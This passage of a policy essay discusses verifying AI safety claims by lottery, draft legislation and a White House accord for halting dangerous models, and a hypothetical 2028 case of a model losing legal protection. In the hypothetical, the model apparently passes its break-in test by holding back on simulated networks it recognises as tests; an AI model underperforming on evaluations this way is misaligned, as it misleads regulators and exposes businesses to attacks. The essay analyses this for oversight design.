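Charnock and colleagues would initially send serious or unresolved concerns to the developer's board and add a route to government as the practice matures. A regulator that has granted legal protection should receive any finding that contradicts the pass at the same time as the board, so that it doesn't have to wait for the board to act.

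### Choosing what to check by lottery

There are too few evaluators to work inside every company, so a regulator also needs a way to choose which passing results to recheck. Navaie (2026), in *Epistemic Norms for AI Safety and Alignment Research*, proposes selecting safety claims for outside verification by lottery. A predetermined share of the claims would have to undergo independent reproduction or adversarial testing. Researchers would also publish digital fingerprints of their main files to make any later substitution detectable.

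The proposal is for research claims, but a regulator could run a similar lottery among protected models. The chance of selection has to be high enough to make cheating unprofitable. Suppose faking its test records saves a developer $10 million, losing the protection would cost it $200 million, and a check exposes a fake half the time. Faking is then unprofitable only if the developer's model has more than a 10 percent chance of being selected.

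A stricter lottery needs more evaluators. With 20 protected models and a one-in-four chance of selection every six months, evaluators would do about ten extra evaluations a year. An agency that could run two three-week evaluations at once would spend about 15 weeks a year on them.

Navaie argues that a lottery also prevents laboratories from avoiding checks by presenting their strongest claims as less important. The draw covers only the two most serious categories of claim, so this works only if someone other than the laboratory decides how important a claim is. A regulator can avoid this problem by entering every protected model in the draw.

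Nobody has yet shown that the lottery works, and Navaie describes the wider code of practice it belongs to as a proposal that still needs validation. In a pilot study of ten papers on AI alignment, Navaie found none that cited an independent check of its central claim. The sample was small and only one person assessed the papers, but the result suggests that researchers rarely arrange such checks voluntarily. Navaie concedes that even with a lottery, a rich laboratory could produce convincing records with little substance.

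Navaie aims for "auditability rather than certification", which means outsiders can reconstruct and challenge a claim even if nobody can prove the system is safe. This is also a sensible goal for a safe harbour, because a regulator can check whether a developer kept complete and unaltered records much more reliably than it can establish that a model is harmless.

### Who can act on bad news

Withdrawing a presumption removes a developer's advantage in court, but the developer can keep selling the model if it thinks the profits outweigh the risk of lawsuits. Miranda Bogen of the Center for Democracy and Technology made a related point, that outside testers "can't change companies' behavior without a complementary suite of tools", as quoted in Broadband Breakfast's *CDT's Miranda Bogen Presses for AI Audits That Can Change Company Behavior* (2026). She cited the limits of outside checks in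 finance and aviation.

Anthropic has circulated a draft federal bill that would give the government one such tool. Politico obtained the draft in October 2026, and CNA's *Anthropic quietly pitches its own AI safety Bill to US lawmakers* summarises Politico's report. Evaluators registered with the Department of Commerce would periodically assess developers and their frontier models. An evaluator that found an "imminent enumerated risk" would have to tell the department within 72 hours of completing the assessment. The department could then ask a federal judge in Washington, D.C., to suspend the model.

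The judge could do so only if the model created a foreseeable and imminent risk of a disaster, meaning more than $1 billion in damage or more than 50 people killed or badly hurt. The risk would also have to come from a biological weapon, a cyberattack or the model's escape from its developer's control. If criminals were about to use a model to cause $20 million of damage at each of 40 companies, the expected total of $800 million would be too low.

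The 72-hour reporting deadline should run from the discovery of a danger. As CNA describes it, the 72 hours start only when the evaluator finishes the assessment, so an evaluator that finds a serious problem on the second day of a three-week assessment could wait almost three weeks before the deadline starts to run.

Requiring a court order protects developers from officials who act for political reasons or on weak evidence. Anthropic has itself faced a sudden government restriction. The News International's *What Anthropic's draft AI bill would let Washington block?* reports that US export controls led the company to halt access to two of its models from 12 June to 1 July 2026. But the draft bill would also bar every other federal agency from suspending a model, even if the Department of Commerce declined to go to court. Business Today's *Anthropic quietly pitches draft bill to limit how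 Washington halts dangerous AI* adds that the bill would override state and local rules on risk disclosure, outside audits and incident reporting.

Charlie Bullock of the Institute for Law & AI, a think tank, called the draft "pretty reasonable" but weaker than the FRONTIER Act, which would let the government itself halt dangerous deployments. Other safety advocates were angrier, arguing that the draft would make a dangerous model harder to stop. *Anthropic to revise its leaked AI safety bill after a safety backlash* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that Anthropic promised to revise the draft. In early November, *Anthropic Proposes Its Own AI Safety Bill* (Baker Botts, 2026) still described it as an early, private draft.

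The White House Accord on Super Intelligence leaves the response to the companies. President Trump and six technology companies, including Anthropic and OpenAI, signed it on 29 September 2026. According to the Associated Press article *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to 'self-police' AI development* (September 2026), the Accord covers internal controls, an external auditor and a board committee. Tam, a lawyer at Baker McKenzie, counts it among the voluntary safeguards the administration has favoured. Companies can carry out these commitments without waiting for Congress, and a board can respond to a much smaller danger than a judge could under Anthropic's draft. However, the Accord gives no official the legal power to overrule a board that ignores its auditor.

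A regulator should need less proof to withdraw a presumption than to halt a model. Withdrawal only returns the developer to the law that applies to everyone else, so credible evidence that the passing result was wrong should be enough. Halting a model can cut off customers who depend on it, which justifies requiring stronger evidence and a quick court review. A regulator also needs powers between these two, such as ordering tighter filters or restricting who can use the model.

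### One model from application to withdrawal

This hypothetical case uses the sample protocol for office networks. Under the law, a developer with a pass gets a rebuttable presumption of reasonable care for break-ins at ordinary offices. Developers must report contrary evidence within 72 hours, every protected model enters a quarterly lottery, and evaluators are embedded at the developer.

| Date in 2028 | What happens | The regulator's decision |
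|---|---|---|
| 10 January | The developer applies, files the model's fingerprint and discloses a practice run with no break-ins on 20 networks | Accepts the application and keeps the practice result on file |
| 7 February | The model breaks into 1 of 72 networks | Records a fail, so the developer delays the release |
| 20 March | A retrained version breaks into none of 86 newly drawn networks | Records a pass that expires on 20 September; the developer releases the model |
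| 18 April | The developer asks to add a web browser to the model's tools | Explains that this would end the protection until a retest; the developer postpones the change |
| 2 May | Criminals use the model to break into an accounting firm, which loses $3 million | Asks for the records of the attack, which don't show how much expert help the criminals had |
| 9 May | During authorised security work, the model breaks into a real office network without help; an engineer tells a manager, who doesn't report it | Knows nothing, and the reporting deadline passes on 12 May |
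| 6 June | Criminals use the model against a chain of dental clinics, which loses $8 million | Opens an inquiry |
| 3 July | The lottery selects the model | Orders a retest that includes extra training |
| 24 July | After training on solutions to 30 networks, a copy of the model breaks into 21 of 60 others; the developer's previous model, with the same training, breaks into 2 | Suspends the presumption for any new harm |
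| 31 July | An embedded evaluator finds the engineer's message | Gives the developer notice and two weeks to respond |
| 18 August | The developer admits that the manager read the message on 9 May | Withdraws the presumption, with effect from 12 May |
| 25 August | Criminals use the model against a law firm, which loses $6 million | Has no protection left to withdraw |

The regulator suspended the presumption in July without deciding why the model had passed in March, and without evidence that anyone at the company had acted dishonestly. The comparison with the previous model makes it unlikely that the extra training alone taught the copy to break in. The developer may have accidentally taught the model to hold back in simulated networks, without removing its ability to break in, when it retrained the model after its first failure.

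The accounting firm has the weakest case, because the attack happened a week before the developer learned of the danger. The developer keeps the presumption for that attack because it can show that it had offered the evaluator the access needed for extra training, which the protocol didn't yet require. The accounting firm can still win if it proves carelessness, and it can use the failed February test as evidence.

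The dental clinics don't have to overcome the presumption, because the developer should have reported the engineer's message by 12 May. The message will help them prove that the developer was careless, but they also have to show that the attack would have failed without the model. The law firm is in the strongest position, because the developer was still selling the model a month after the retest revealed the danger.

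If the engineer had written the message on 9 March and the manager had hidden it from the evaluator, the developer would have obtained the pass by concealment. The presumption would then never have applied, and the accounting firm could have sued under ordinary law too.

In September the developer applies for a new evaluation. The regulator refuses to use the old protocol, because another 99 networks would reveal little if the model still recognises them as tests. It requires extra training on every future attempt and still applies the limit on retests.

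The model is still on sale. The three attacks cost $17 million in total, so under Anthropic's draft bill a judge could suspend the model only if other evidence showed an imminent risk of a much larger disaster. Under the White House Accord, the company would decide whether to suspend it. To protect the next office, the regulator would need its own power to order tighter safeguards or limit access to the model.
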